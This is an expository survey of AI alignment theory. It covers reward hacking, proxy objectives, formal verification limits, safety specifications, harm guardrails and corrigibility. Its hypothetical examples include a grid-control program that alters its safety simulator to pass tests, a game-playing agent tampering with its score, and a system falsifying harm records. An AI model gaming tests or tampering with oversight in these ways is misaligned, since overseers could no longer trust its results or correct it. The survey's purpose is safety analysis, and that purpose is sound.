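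A rough objective can still be much better than an incomplete one. If the robot counts savings but treats a shortage of comfort as a thousand times worse than it is, it stops near the fourth row, where the harm is about 1 instead of 1,024. This supports Russell's premise, but only because the robot's objective gives each good more value when it is scarce. If the robot valued every unit of comfort at 2 and every unit of savings at 1, it would borrow to the limit again, even though its objective includes everything the household cares about.

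Cross and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In some states, nobody can have more of one good without giving up some of another. When the possible states are bounded, some objective that counts every good will lead to the worst of these. Getting the basics right therefore requires getting the trade-offs between goods right, at every level the machine might reach.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

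In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxy rewards that a machine could safely increase in any way it found. They call a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, any change in policy that raises the proxy reward leaves the true reward the same or higher.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

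The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0.4) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1.4). Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this second result with a minor condition that excludes lists in which the policies differ along only one dimension.

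Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions may be better used as aids to training than as targets to optimise. They add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the worst mistake it can cause is trivial. A proxy that is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere may well be hackable, but in the earlier example the loss can't exceed 2 out of 100. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition clearly too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive result by comparing only the best policy for its proxy with a reference policy. The result doesn't cover other policies a machine might try on the way to the best one.

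Experiments have found this danger in some settings but not all. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies for nine simulated settings and found reward hacking in five. In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-3-generation language models. Großmann recounts that optimising harder against a learned reward first improved performance on a separate gold standard and then reduced it. He also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found related failures when a system, without further training, generates several answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

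Selection alone can do this. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an error that makes the reward model score it above every answer without such an error. The highest-scoring of ten answers will contain such an error about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but a larger search is more likely to include an answer it misjudges.

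### Whether smarter machines need better values

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses almost exactly the question Russell left open. It considers a machine that knows how the world works and pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. In the paper's model, competence makes a bad objective dangerous. A superintelligent robot with a random objective may rearrange the world to suit that objective, while a robot with a random control program will probably fall over and lie there.

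They ask how many bits of information about people's true values the objective must contain to keep performance above a safety threshold. The answer is at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ v).

Here V† is the threshold and v is roughly what people would get if the machine optimised an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between coin flips with heads probabilities V† and v. The last term, p, is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any one particular outcome. A small p raises the requirement because a machine that knows only one safe outcome probably can't reach it, so it needs to know many alternatives.

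With V† at 0.5 and v at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, the information in 4 billion yes-or-no answers. That is a lot for people to provide, though any phone could store it. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures. For a program that maintains a company's software, an outcome is an entire history of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

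The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one fire is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. This is a very strong assumption, and people's values are clearly more regular. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same value, and argue that the requirement may stay just as large if similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. But the values of different groups are still independent, whereas the houses in the Minecraft experiment had much in common.

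Whether mostly right values prevent serious harm therefore depends mainly on how far they carry over from familiar cases to new ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes studying this directly by training a system on some proxies for the true objective and testing it on others not used in training. Such tests could show that the system has learned more than the measures its trainers used. They would be less informative about outcomes too strange for any available proxy to cover.

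Marklund and colleagues illustrate such an outcome with a program that runs an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program raises the thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A less capable program might not be able to do either. The engineers could forbid both changes if they thought of them, but a more capable program would have more options than they could list.

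A rough objective that is safe for a weak machine may not be safe for a strong one, unless the error is small in every situation the strong one can reach. This applies to objectives fixed in advance. In Russell's later design, the machine keeps learning what people want. Marklund and colleagues name that as a possible remedy but leave open under what conditions it would work.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

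A machine that keeps learning may eventually correct every error in its values but do lasting damage first. Suppose a robot arrives in a house with two unmarked switches. One turns on the heating, which is worth 1 a day from then on. The other floods the house and ruins it for good, so every later day is worth 0. The robot can't tell which is which without pressing one.

The robot can't solve this by trial and error. If it presses a switch at random, it has an even chance of losing 1 a day forever. If it never presses either, it is certain to lose 1 a day. Either way, its average regret doesn't approach zero, however long it runs. A theorem can therefore guarantee vanishing regret only if its assumptions exclude such traps or give the machine some other source of information. The guarantee for assistance games excludes them by treating every round as separate.

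Convergence in belief comes too late to prevent the harm, because the robot learns exactly what both switches do only by flooding the house. If its designers measure regret against the best policy still available, the robot appears to have converged perfectly, since no other action would do any better in a ruined house. A guarantee of bounded harm therefore has to cover the first time the robot presses the switch.

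### Caution, advice and weaker optimisation

A pessimistic machine judges each plan by the worst of the hypotheses it still considers plausible. Suppose a robot is 99.999% sure that leaving the coffee on the heating plate is safe, which would be worth 0.2 cups of coffee to its owner, but sees a 0.001% chance of a fire as bad as losing 10,000 cups. The expected value of leaving the plate on is about 0.1 cups, so a robot that maximizes expected value leaves it on, while a pessimistic one switches it off.

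This puts a bound on harm. If doing nothing is worth 0 under every hypothesis, the plan with the best worst case is worth at least 0 under every hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is among them, the plan's true expected value is therefore at least 0 too. But a pessimistic robot that considers enough hypotheses will do nothing, since the coffee grinder might also start a fire. Its designers can make it useful by having it ignore any hypothesis with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01%. The robot will then make coffee, but it will also leave the plate on. And where inaction is itself dangerous, as at the dam in a storm, there may be no safe plan.

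Delegation uses a human adviser to avoid the trap. The house's owner knows which switch controls the heating. If the robot hands her every decision that might be irreversible, it can watch her press the switch once, with a penalty of 0.1 for the trouble. If 1,000 hypotheses remain and each demonstration rules out at least half of them, ten demonstrations are enough to identify the right one. The robot then avoids the traps its adviser knows how to avoid.

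The protection also fails if she makes a mistake, such as pressing the wrong switch and flooding the house. She must be available for every dangerous decision, and the robot must recognise which decisions are dangerous. The protection is weakest for tasks that no person knows how to do, and those tasks are among the main reasons for building very capable machines.

Designers can also limit how hard a machine optimises. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of actions instead of taking the top one. Suppose one in a million of the actions a person might ordinarily take is disastrous, and q is 1%. Even if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%, the machine's chance of picking one is one in 10,000. But it will rarely pick the best action. Großmann's warning that rare failures accumulate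 also applies, since a million such choices could produce a hundred disasters.

Marklund and colleagues prove that some intermediate amount of optimisation can be better than none. Their machine maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from a safe baseline),

where a larger λ means stronger optimisation. For any positive amount of information about people's values, however small, there is a proxy and a value of λ that beats the baseline, provided that the baseline policies aren't all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early. The theorem doesn't tell them how to find the right λ for the proxy they have, or how large the gain will be.

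Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted goods fixed. In the household example, this prevents the robot from spending the savings, but it also prevents it from improving comfort, because all the money is already in use. Alternatively, they propose letting the owner revise the objective as the robot works. She could tell it to raise comfort, then watch the savings fall and stop it when there are five units of each. With more goods, she would repeatedly let it increase the good she currently cares about most at the expense of the one she cares about least, while holding the others fixed. Under their assumptions about diminishing returns, this converges on the best possible state.

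To do this, she must know which goods she cares about most at each stage, and the robot must not change things faster than she can respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder her from changing its objective, so the method works only if the robot already accepts correction.

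## Limits on proving how an AI system will behave

Even if people agree on exactly what a machine must do, they still need a proof that its program meets this specification. Engineers already produce such proofs for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification. The proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. But it applies to a program on a computer of known design, whereas a robot acts in surroundings its designers only partly know.

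### What a proof assumes about the world

Russell and colleagues describe the general form of a theorem about a machine: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the machine's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. Verification means proving this statement, and validation means finding out whether φ is true and whether ψ is what people want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible may provably meet that requirement and still leave the floor dirty, because it can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. Russell and colleagues add that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

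Russell explained to Quanta Magazine how to make φ more reliable in air traffic control. Nobody can predict exactly what each aircraft will do, so the proof uses a very conservative description, such as a limit on acceleration. The theorem then holds for real aircraft as long as they stay within that description. In a simplified example, a program checks all positions every ten seconds, and no aircraft flies faster than 300 metres a second. Two aircraft can approach each other by at most 6 km between checks, so a pair more than 6 km apart can't collide before the next check, whatever the pilots do and whatever the weather. If one of them dives at 400 metres a second, the gap can close by 7 km and the proof no longer applies. Designers can assume a higher top speed, but then they must keep aircraft further apart.

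Choosing an envelope for human behaviour is much harder. The widest one would allow for every kind of mistake, so it would certainly include the truth. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that any behaviour would then be compatible with any values, so the machine would learn nothing. A narrower envelope lets the machine learn but may exclude something real, such as the smoker's habit. Air traffic control avoids this problem because the program doesn't have to infer what the pilots want from how they fly.

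Engineers also use assumptions they know to be false. Russell compares his assumption of a rational human to one of these, the perfectly rigid beam. If the calculated forces would bend a real beam only slightly, the engineer can be reasonably confident in the result, because engineers know how steel bends and can estimate how much the false assumption matters. Designers of a machine that learns values have no comparable theory of human error. Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in the model of human rationality can cause very large errors in the inferred values.

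Testing can expose a false assumption, but Russell notes that a successful test doesn't prove the system will work in other circumstances. To be 95% confident that a kitchen robot starts a fire on fewer than one morning in a million, its makers would need about 3 million trial mornings without a fire, and those would have to be a random sample of the mornings on which people will use it. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of this kind, but Russell and colleagues say these guarantees mostly cover unrealistic settings and require prohibitively large samples even there.

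### Side channels and missing models

In cryptography, a system can be insecure even when the proof of its security is correct. Suppose a lock has a four-digit code, and someone proves that a thief who learns only whether each guess opens it will need about 5,000 guesses on average. But the lock checks the digits one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so a longer delay means more digits are right. A thief who times the lock can find each digit in at most ten guesses, and the whole code in at most 40. The delay is a side channel, a source of information that the proof's model of the lock leaves out.

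Russell warns in *Human Compatible* that theorems about beneficial machines can fail in the same way. They typically treat the program as separate from the world, except for its official inputs and outputs, but a real program runs on a physical computer that its own actions may affect. He gave Quanta Magazine the example of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. It would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, as written, never changes its goal of raising the score, because all its actions are moves within the game. If DQN had a robot arm, it could tamper with the console that produces the score. The proof about its goal would still be correct, but people would also need a proof that it never tampers with the console, which Russell said is harder.

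Proofs about software also leave out ordinary physical failures. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally checked the design of its landing computer. This could rule out errors in the design, but not a torn parachute or a defective transistor. Similarly, a proof about the design of a kitchen robot applies to an actual robot only if its hardware and software match that design.

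For some of the most serious dangers, nobody can write an adequate φ. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this objection about biology, saying that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Sceptics add that even a complete set of physical laws wouldn't be enough, because predicting what a substance does to someone also requires detailed data about that person's body. Advocates of verification reply that designers can choose systems simple enough to model, and that AI is making proofs much easier to find. Both points are reasonable, but a faster theorem prover doesn't supply missing facts about cells or people. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

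### Rice's theorem

Even with a perfect description of the world, there is a limit to what a general procedure can determine about programs. In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property. This applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, provided that some programs have it and others don't.

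Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever open a gas tap. For any program M, one could write a new program that simulates M and opens the tap if M ever stops. The checker's answer for the new program would then show whether M stops. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem rules out only methods that work for every program, so it is still possible to prove something about a particular program. Suppose a robot's learned software can request any temperature, but the last line of its code sends the heater either the requested temperature or 90 degrees, whichever is lower. One can prove that the heater will never receive an instruction above 90 degrees without understanding the learned software. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Designers can reject any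 program the checker can't approve and write another.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims that theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel make any sufficiently expressive AI system undecidable and unpredictable. Some questions about what such a system will do may well be undecidable, but it doesn't follow that these include the questions people care about. The heater limit, for example, can be proved however unpredictable the requests are.

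### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems. They conclude that designers should build systems from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every system to be certain to halt.

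A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a program could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs, so any property of its outputs that a program can test is decidable. Checking every input is rarely practical, since an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a filter. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts, so the whole system's output provably passes the judge's check. The heater limit is a simple filter like this. A filter for human values would need a judge that recognises outputs consistent with those values, and Melo and colleagues say that defining that judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up, as when a robot repeatedly asks to keep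 the oven on for one more minute.

The guarantee can also fail if the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent that plans, acts and looks at the result. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, they propose giving it the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a running cost that eventually exceeds any reward. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it works only if the system really does maximise U, which would itself need a proof. A counter outside the system's control doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do.

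The paper's title is also too strong, because halting alone doesn't make behaviour decidable. For example, a program could accept any whole number n, simulate M for n steps, and open the gas tap if M has stopped by then. This program halts for every n, but there is an n that opens the tap if and only if M eventually stops, and no procedure can decide that for every M. Exhaustive checking also requires a limit on the inputs, which the neural-network example has. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a halting system isn't necessarily aligned or practical to check, and that their article rephrases established theorems.

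### What it costs to check a neural network

Checking a network doesn't always require going through its inputs one by one. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network that receives a sensor reading x between 0 and 1 and sets a heater's power to

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

The task is to prove that the power y never exceeds 1. A quick method finds the largest output of each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so this method proves only that y is at most 2, which isn't enough. An exact method divides the infinitely many possible readings into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit outputs zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, the first unit outputs zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

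Verification is difficult because each additional unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, although many combinations may never occur. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast on every network. For one class of transformers, the type of network used in language models, he cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results, and that particular systems or properties may be much easier to check.

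Proof is easier when a problem has a favourable structure, as some problems in hardware design do. In 2023 engineers reported a proof that a design for dividing double-precision numbers was correct for all of its roughly 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs. By dividing the problem into smaller parts, they kept the computing time to 7.5 hours. However, engineers usually verify only small parts of a chip formally and test the larger design by simulation.

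The properties that people can state for a neural network are also limited. A typical one is that its answer stays the same when every pixel in an image changes by less than some small amount. For a kitchen robot, such a proof could show that slightly brighter light won't make it mistake the cat in a particular image for a chicken, but not that it recognises every cat, because nobody has a formula for which images contain one.

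*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, argues that no checker for sufficiently expressive systems can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. A sound checker never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one runs in a reasonable time. The two ways of checking the heater network illustrate this trade-off. The quick method is sound and tractable but not complete, since it couldn't approve a safe network. The exact method is sound and complete, but it may take too long.

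That conclusion is plausible under standard assumptions about computation, but the preprint overstates it at one point. It assumes that P ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in polynomial time. It then infers that verifying some specifications takes at least exponential time, but the assumption rules out only polynomial time. The trade-off is also less damaging than it sounds, because designers can give up completeness. They need only one useful system that passes a sound check, even if that check rejects other safe systems. The theorem doesn't settle whether a highly capable system could pass such a check.

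*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), another unreviewed preprint, draws a more sweeping conclusion. Its central complexity claim is that verifying whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, even if the check tolerates some error. A single input on which a policy causes harm proves that it is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that no such input exists. The claim concerns highly expressive systems that must be safe on every possible input. It resembles the result about ReLU networks and also leaves open whether a particular system is easy to verify.

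Yao also argues that the set of safe policies has measure zero, so looking for one is like aiming at an infinitely thin target. Even if that is right, it means only that a policy chosen at random has zero probability of being safe, and designers and training methods don't choose policies at random. A temperature chosen at random between 0 and 200 degrees has zero probability of being exactly 90, but the heater limit produces exactly 90 whenever the requested temperature is higher.

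The preprint's main philosophical argument is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, yet could make it safe only with examples drawn from such a list. But people can often label examples correctly without knowing the rule, as English speakers do when they distinguish "cat" from "cut". Yao is right that a finite set of examples leaves many cases open. That is a good reason not to rely on examples alone, but it doesn't show that no AI system can be safety-critical in the engineering sense. The preprint also lists more moderate, practical options for developers, who could limit capability, accept some risk they can't verify, or look for new methods.

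### Programs that change themselves

All these proofs concern a program that doesn't change. Russell told Quanta Magazine that if a program could rewrite itself into any other program, Turing's problem would return, because people can't prove that every possible program has the property they want.

Russell and colleagues describe a further obstacle for a machine that relies on formal proofs and is designing a successor that does the same. Before relying on the successor's proofs, the machine would have to show that the successor's axioms never lead to a false conclusion. If the two share the same axioms, the machine would have to prove its own axioms reliable, and Gödel showed that no consistent, sufficiently strong system can prove even its own consistency. Russell and colleagues said it was unclear whether anyone could overcome this problem. The problem doesn't rule out every guarantee,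 since a machine can check that its successor still contains the heater limit without relying on the successor's reasoning in general.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into another. If the rule makes some safe program unsafe and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will keep its safety status after the next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that persistent safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

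A small example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Each program in the example has answers (a, b, c) to three questions and is safe if a = 0. Each modification replaces a with a + b, leaves b alone and adds 1 to c. A program that starts at (0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0, 2), and keeps changing for ever, but b is always 0, so a stays 0 and the program is provably always safe. The same rule turns the safe program (0, 1, 0) into the unsafe (1, 1, 1), so the rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. As the theorem states, no algorithm can determine whether every program stays safe under this rule, since an arbitrary program may never finish computing b. But a proof is still possible for a program whose b is known. The example is far from a general intelligence, but intelligence isn't one of the theorem's conditions.

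Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any checker which tests a system on a limited set of inputs, and approves it if it behaves correctly on all of them, can approve a system that behaves badly on other inputs. This is a sound argument against relying on tests alone. But he extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time, overlooking those that analyse the system's code. Such a checker can use one line of algebra to prove that a program which doubles whole numbers always produces an even number, which no finite number of tests can show.

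He also argues that having one AI system supervise another only moves the problem, because an adequate supervisor would also be a general, self-modifying system that needs supervision. The supervisor could instead be a small, fixed program that checks proofs. The AI system would have to prove that each proposed action is safe, and the checker would only have to confirm the steps. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method and notes that it would prevent the system from taking a safe action if the proof is too long or complex. He accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, though the system would then lose some of its ability to improve itself.

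A program can learn without rewriting its code. The kitchen robot revises its estimate of its owner's tastes after every cup, but it always applies Bayes' rule in the same way, so a proof of its heater limit can cover every estimate it could reach. If experience can also change the code, the proof has to cover every program that experience could produce. Russell told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that researchers knew little about how far interaction with the world could affect the next version of a program. A theorem about such a machine would have to assume limits on its experiences, just as the air traffic theorem assumes limits on the aircraft.

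## Guarantees built on safety rules instead of full values

The heater limit is easy to prove because it doesn't mention anybody's values. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, propose basing guarantees for much more capable systems on similar requirements. They want to prove that a machine will stay within stated safety limits, which is a much weaker guarantee than the one Russell hopes for, that it will do nearly as well as possible by human values.

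### A robot carrying coffee

Their guarantees have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the machine affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the machine meets the specification if the world model is right. Household robots are among the applications they suggest. Suppose one carries coffee along a hallway:

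- World model: anyone may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. The robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, detects everyone within 1.7 metres, reacts after 0.2 seconds and then takes 0.5 seconds to stop.
- Safety specification: the robot is never moving when it touches someone.
- Verifier: in the 0.7 seconds before the robot stops, a person covers at most 1.4 metres and the robot about 0.23. Together that is less than 1.7 metres, so a robot that brakes whenever it detects someone will have stopped before they touch.

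Like the air traffic proof, this one allows for a set of behaviours instead of predicting where people will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach because they doubt anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to inspect. As with the heater limit, a neural network that nobody understands can plan the trip, as long as it can't override the brake.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the one for the hallway, are at level 3. A specification at level 7 "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Russell thought people might never be able to write one.

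Limited rules also relieve the pressure to optimise, because a machine can satisfy them completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of a machine's specification. The robot that maximised a household's comfort kept borrowing because more comfort always scored higher. A robot that only has to keep the flat above 18 degrees and the savings above zero scores no higher for doing more.

### What counts as harm

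The hallway rule doesn't cover a robot that spills hot coffee on somebody while standing still. Dalrymple and colleagues also want household robots to ensure that no harm comes to people, which requires a definition of harm. Their definition gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for what is normal in the circumstances. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better one.

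Suppose a woman's morning has a default value of 0.7, and it would be worth 0.8 if the robot served her coffee hot and without spilling it. If the robot spills the coffee on her, the morning is worth 0.4. The spill is a harm because 0.4 is below both 0.8 and the default. If the robot lets the coffee go cold, the morning is worth 0.75, which is below 0.8 but above the default, so this isn't a harm. It would be a harm if the default were 0.78. Whoever sets the default therefore decides how much worse the robot can make her morning before it counts as harming her.

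The choice of period and of people also matters. A biscuit with every coffee improves each morning but may shorten her life. Grinding the beans at six is good for her but bad for her neighbour. The definition gives each outcome a single utility, so somebody must first decide how to weigh her interests against her neighbour's, which is the problem the three housemates had with their robot.

Somebody must also choose an acceptable probability. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should do this through collective deliberation, for example by setting how often accidents of a given size may happen each year. The probability must apply to a stated period, because the guarantee weakens over time. By their simple formula, if a world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proven property holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and there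 is one step a second, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and 55% for a week.

The definition also takes the woman's utilities as given. A machine that had to learn them from her behaviour would face the problems of inverse reinforcement learning again, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that these apply to learned specifications. They call their definition only a starting point. It needs less than a full account of her values, though, because preferences among outcomes above the default don't matter. A robot's specification must rank a burn below a normal morning, for example, but it doesn't have to rank coffee against tea.

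### Rules that don't mention harm

Some useful rules don't rely on the concept of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens, and a chip that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. Engineers can state these rules formally because they refer to passwords, sequences, positions or dates.

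A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be hard to formalize. Whether it is harmful to tell someone to stop taking a medicine depends on the illness, the dose and what the person does next, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether borderline advice is harmful.

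Designers can sometimes replace a difficult concept with a rule about the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even though they can't define what it means to recognise every object correctly. The same approach works for Russell's robot that put the cat in the oven. Its makers could require that the oven heat up only after a person has pressed a button on its door, and they could prove that the system follows this rule without specifying anything about cats. But the robot could no longer cook dinner while the family was out, and it could still put the cat in the washing machine, because such a rule prevents only the dangers that somebody thought of.

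Russell has since called for regulation that combines rules of this kind with a limit on risk. Developers would have to show that their system's risk is below a stated level and that the system will not cross certain red lines, which are flat prohibitions, for instance on copying itself to other computers. The 2024 paper already placed the burden of demonstrating safety on developers once a system passes a threshold of risk or capability. It compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

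Both requirements still leave choices to the regulator, who has to decide whether a ban on copying covers routine backups. A limit of one serious accident per million systems a year would still permit a hundred accidents a year if people used a hundred million systems. These are value judgements, though regulators and the public can argue about them openly before anyone builds the machine.

### A bound on the probability of harm

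A machine that doesn't know exactly which actions are harmful could still estimate each action's risk of harm and refuse those that are too risky. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when such an estimate is high enough not to understate the risk. Their guardrail considers many theories of how the world works, each giving a probability that an action will cause harm.

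Suppose a robot is deciding whether to leave the coffee pot on, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability after the evidence so far | Chance of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| The pot switches itself off | 90% | 0.1% |
| The switch sometimes sticks | 9% | 2% |
| The switch is broken | 1% | 90% |

The average risk is about 1.2%. An average can be far too low if the correct theory has a low probability, so Bengio and colleagues make the guardrail pessimistic, like the robot that switched off the heating plate. It uses the highest risk given by any plausible theory. They count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is 0.05, the sticking switch is plausible and the broken one isn't, so the estimated risk is 2%. If α is 0.005, the broken switch is plausible too, and the estimate rises to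 90%.

They prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, for any action at any time. This holds even if the robot's own actions influence what it observes. In the example, suppose the three theories were equally likely at the start and the robot's owner accepts a δ of 1%. Then α must be below 0.0033, and the guardrail has to use the 90%. A simpler rule works if every observation is an independent sample from an unchanging world. After enough data, it is safe to use the theory for which the probability times the predicted risk is highest. But a robot that learns while it acts doesn't get such data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

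The true theory must have a prior probability above zero. If nobody had thought of a broken switch, the guardrail would never have estimated the risk at more than 2%. To set α, the designers also need to know roughly how much prior probability they gave the true theory, even though they don't know which theory is true.

Developers don't need to write a definition of harm for this method, but they do need to supply data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They discuss one danger in such data. Two theories may agree on everything except that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence favours either theory. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the theory about actual harm treats tampering as harmful.

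They tested the guardrails on a simulated machine with ten actions. An agent had up to 25 turns to collect rewards, but the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but collected little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine exploded often. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk.

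With 1,024 theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% reliability requires an α below 0.00005. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover the settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of six open problems. The threshold for a single action also has to be much lower than it might seem, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

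### Five objectives in order of priority

Designers could also avoid defining harm by ensuring that people can always stop the machine. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five objectives:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Avoid actions that greatly change what the machine could still achieve on other goals, since these may be irreversible.
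5. Do the task well.

The machine maximises a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that sacrificing a higher objective for lower ones never raises the total. Suppose a task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 73 and acting without it scores −73, a difference of 146. The machine could gain at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on caution and 20 on the task by acting without approval. These gains total 145, so it always waits.

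When the robot in the off-switch game was 99% sure of its owner's wishes, it booked a holiday without asking. With these weights it would ask however sure it was, because its reason to wait doesn't depend on uncertainty. This removes the problem of a machine that is confident and wrong, but always asking can lead to worse results. In the file-deletion game that Garber and colleagues analysed, an assistant that always asks and can't explain what it sees earns 1 on average instead of 1.75. A robot with these weights would also wait for approval before pulling out a child it saw fall into a pond.

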